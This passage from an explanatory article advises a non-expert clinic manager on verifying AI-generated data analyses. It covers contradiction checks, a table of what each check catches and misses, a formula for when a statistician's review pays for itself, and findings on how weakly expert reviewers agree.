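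Gorbett's study suggests another check, asking about opposite statements in separate chats. If a tool agrees both that Monday has the highest rate of missed appointments and that some other day does, one of its answers must be wrong. In the study, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, the models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so consistent answers don't show that the tool is right.

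| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a total with a trusted figure | Dropped or duplicated rows | Any error that leaves the total unchanged |
| Compare each claim with its number | Reversed or exaggerated conclusions | A wrong number |
| Ask about the opposite statement in a new chat | Contradictory answers | Consistent mistakes |
| Ask for a plain sentence saying what the number measures | A calculation that doesn't fit the question | A relevant fact that is missing from the file |
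| Try the change on a random group | A mistaken claim about cause and effect | Small effects, unless the group is large |

The most natural check is whether the answer seems plausible, but this works only when the user already has a good idea of the answer. Bock gives the example of a report that puts a brand's market share at 21% when it is 12%. Someone who commissioned the research to find out the share has no reason to doubt the higher figure. The manager can better judge figures about her own clinic. She would probably notice if a report said that half of her patients miss their appointments, but she would not notice if it said 8% instead of 10%.

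The checks in the first three rows cannot reveal the fault in the discount email analysis, and they usually miss method errors too. Finding such faults requires a trial or someone who knows statistics.

### When to ask a human expert

Human review now costs far more than the analysis being reviewed. Each analysis in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* took an AI agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, which would buy very little of a statistician's time. Having an expert check every analysis would remove most of the reason for using AI.

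A review is worth paying for when:

chance the analysis is wrong × chance the expert finds the error × loss from acting on it > cost of the review

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a review costs £150, the tool is wrong 20% of the time and the expert finds half of its errors. The review then pays for itself if acting on a wrong answer would cost more than £1,500, so it would be worthwhile before spending £5,000 on a reminder system but not before changing one week's email. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, the threshold would rise to £6,000. The manager would have to guess the two probabilities, but she knows better than anyone what a wrong answer would cost.

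A non-expert can decide reasonably well which answers an expert should check, even if she can't judge the analysis herself. An answer is worth an expert's review if it will lead to spending that she can't reverse, or affect a patient's treatment or someone's job. Answers with words such as "because", "raised" and "reduced" are also worth checking, because they make claims about cause and effect, where models are less reliable. It is harder for her to tell which ordinary-looking answers contain a subtle error, and she would miss most of those if she asked an expert to check only the answers she found suspicious.

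Disagreement between two tools could help select cases for an expert to review, but only if the tools make different errors. In the example with independent errors, an expert who saw only the 32 disagreements would see 16 of the first tool's 20 errors. In the example with shared errors, the expert would see 10 disagreements, which include only 5 of the 20 errors.

Experts aren't a perfect standard either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field agreed only weakly about which analyses had a serious fault (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They read short summaries of the finished work. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three reviewers assessed 280 AI-assisted research projects against a standard set of criteria, and their agreement was 0.67 on a similar but not identical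 scale. A reviewer with clear criteria may give a more dependable verdict than one asked only whether the report looks all right.

The reviewer also has to be able to check the analysis. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that requiring human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers can't perform it. If a colleague of the clinic manager signs off the report without knowing statistics, the signature provides little assurance. Even a statistician can't learn from the report and the file alone that the clinic texts only patients with mobile numbers.

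For a small organisation, an expert's time is probably best spent before the analysis, on the short conversation that an analyst would once have had with the manager. The expert could also choose the method for the clinic's monthly report, so that one fee covers many analyses. The manager would then need to consult the expert again only when the question, the data or the way the clinic sends reminders changes, and she is the person most likely to know when that happens.
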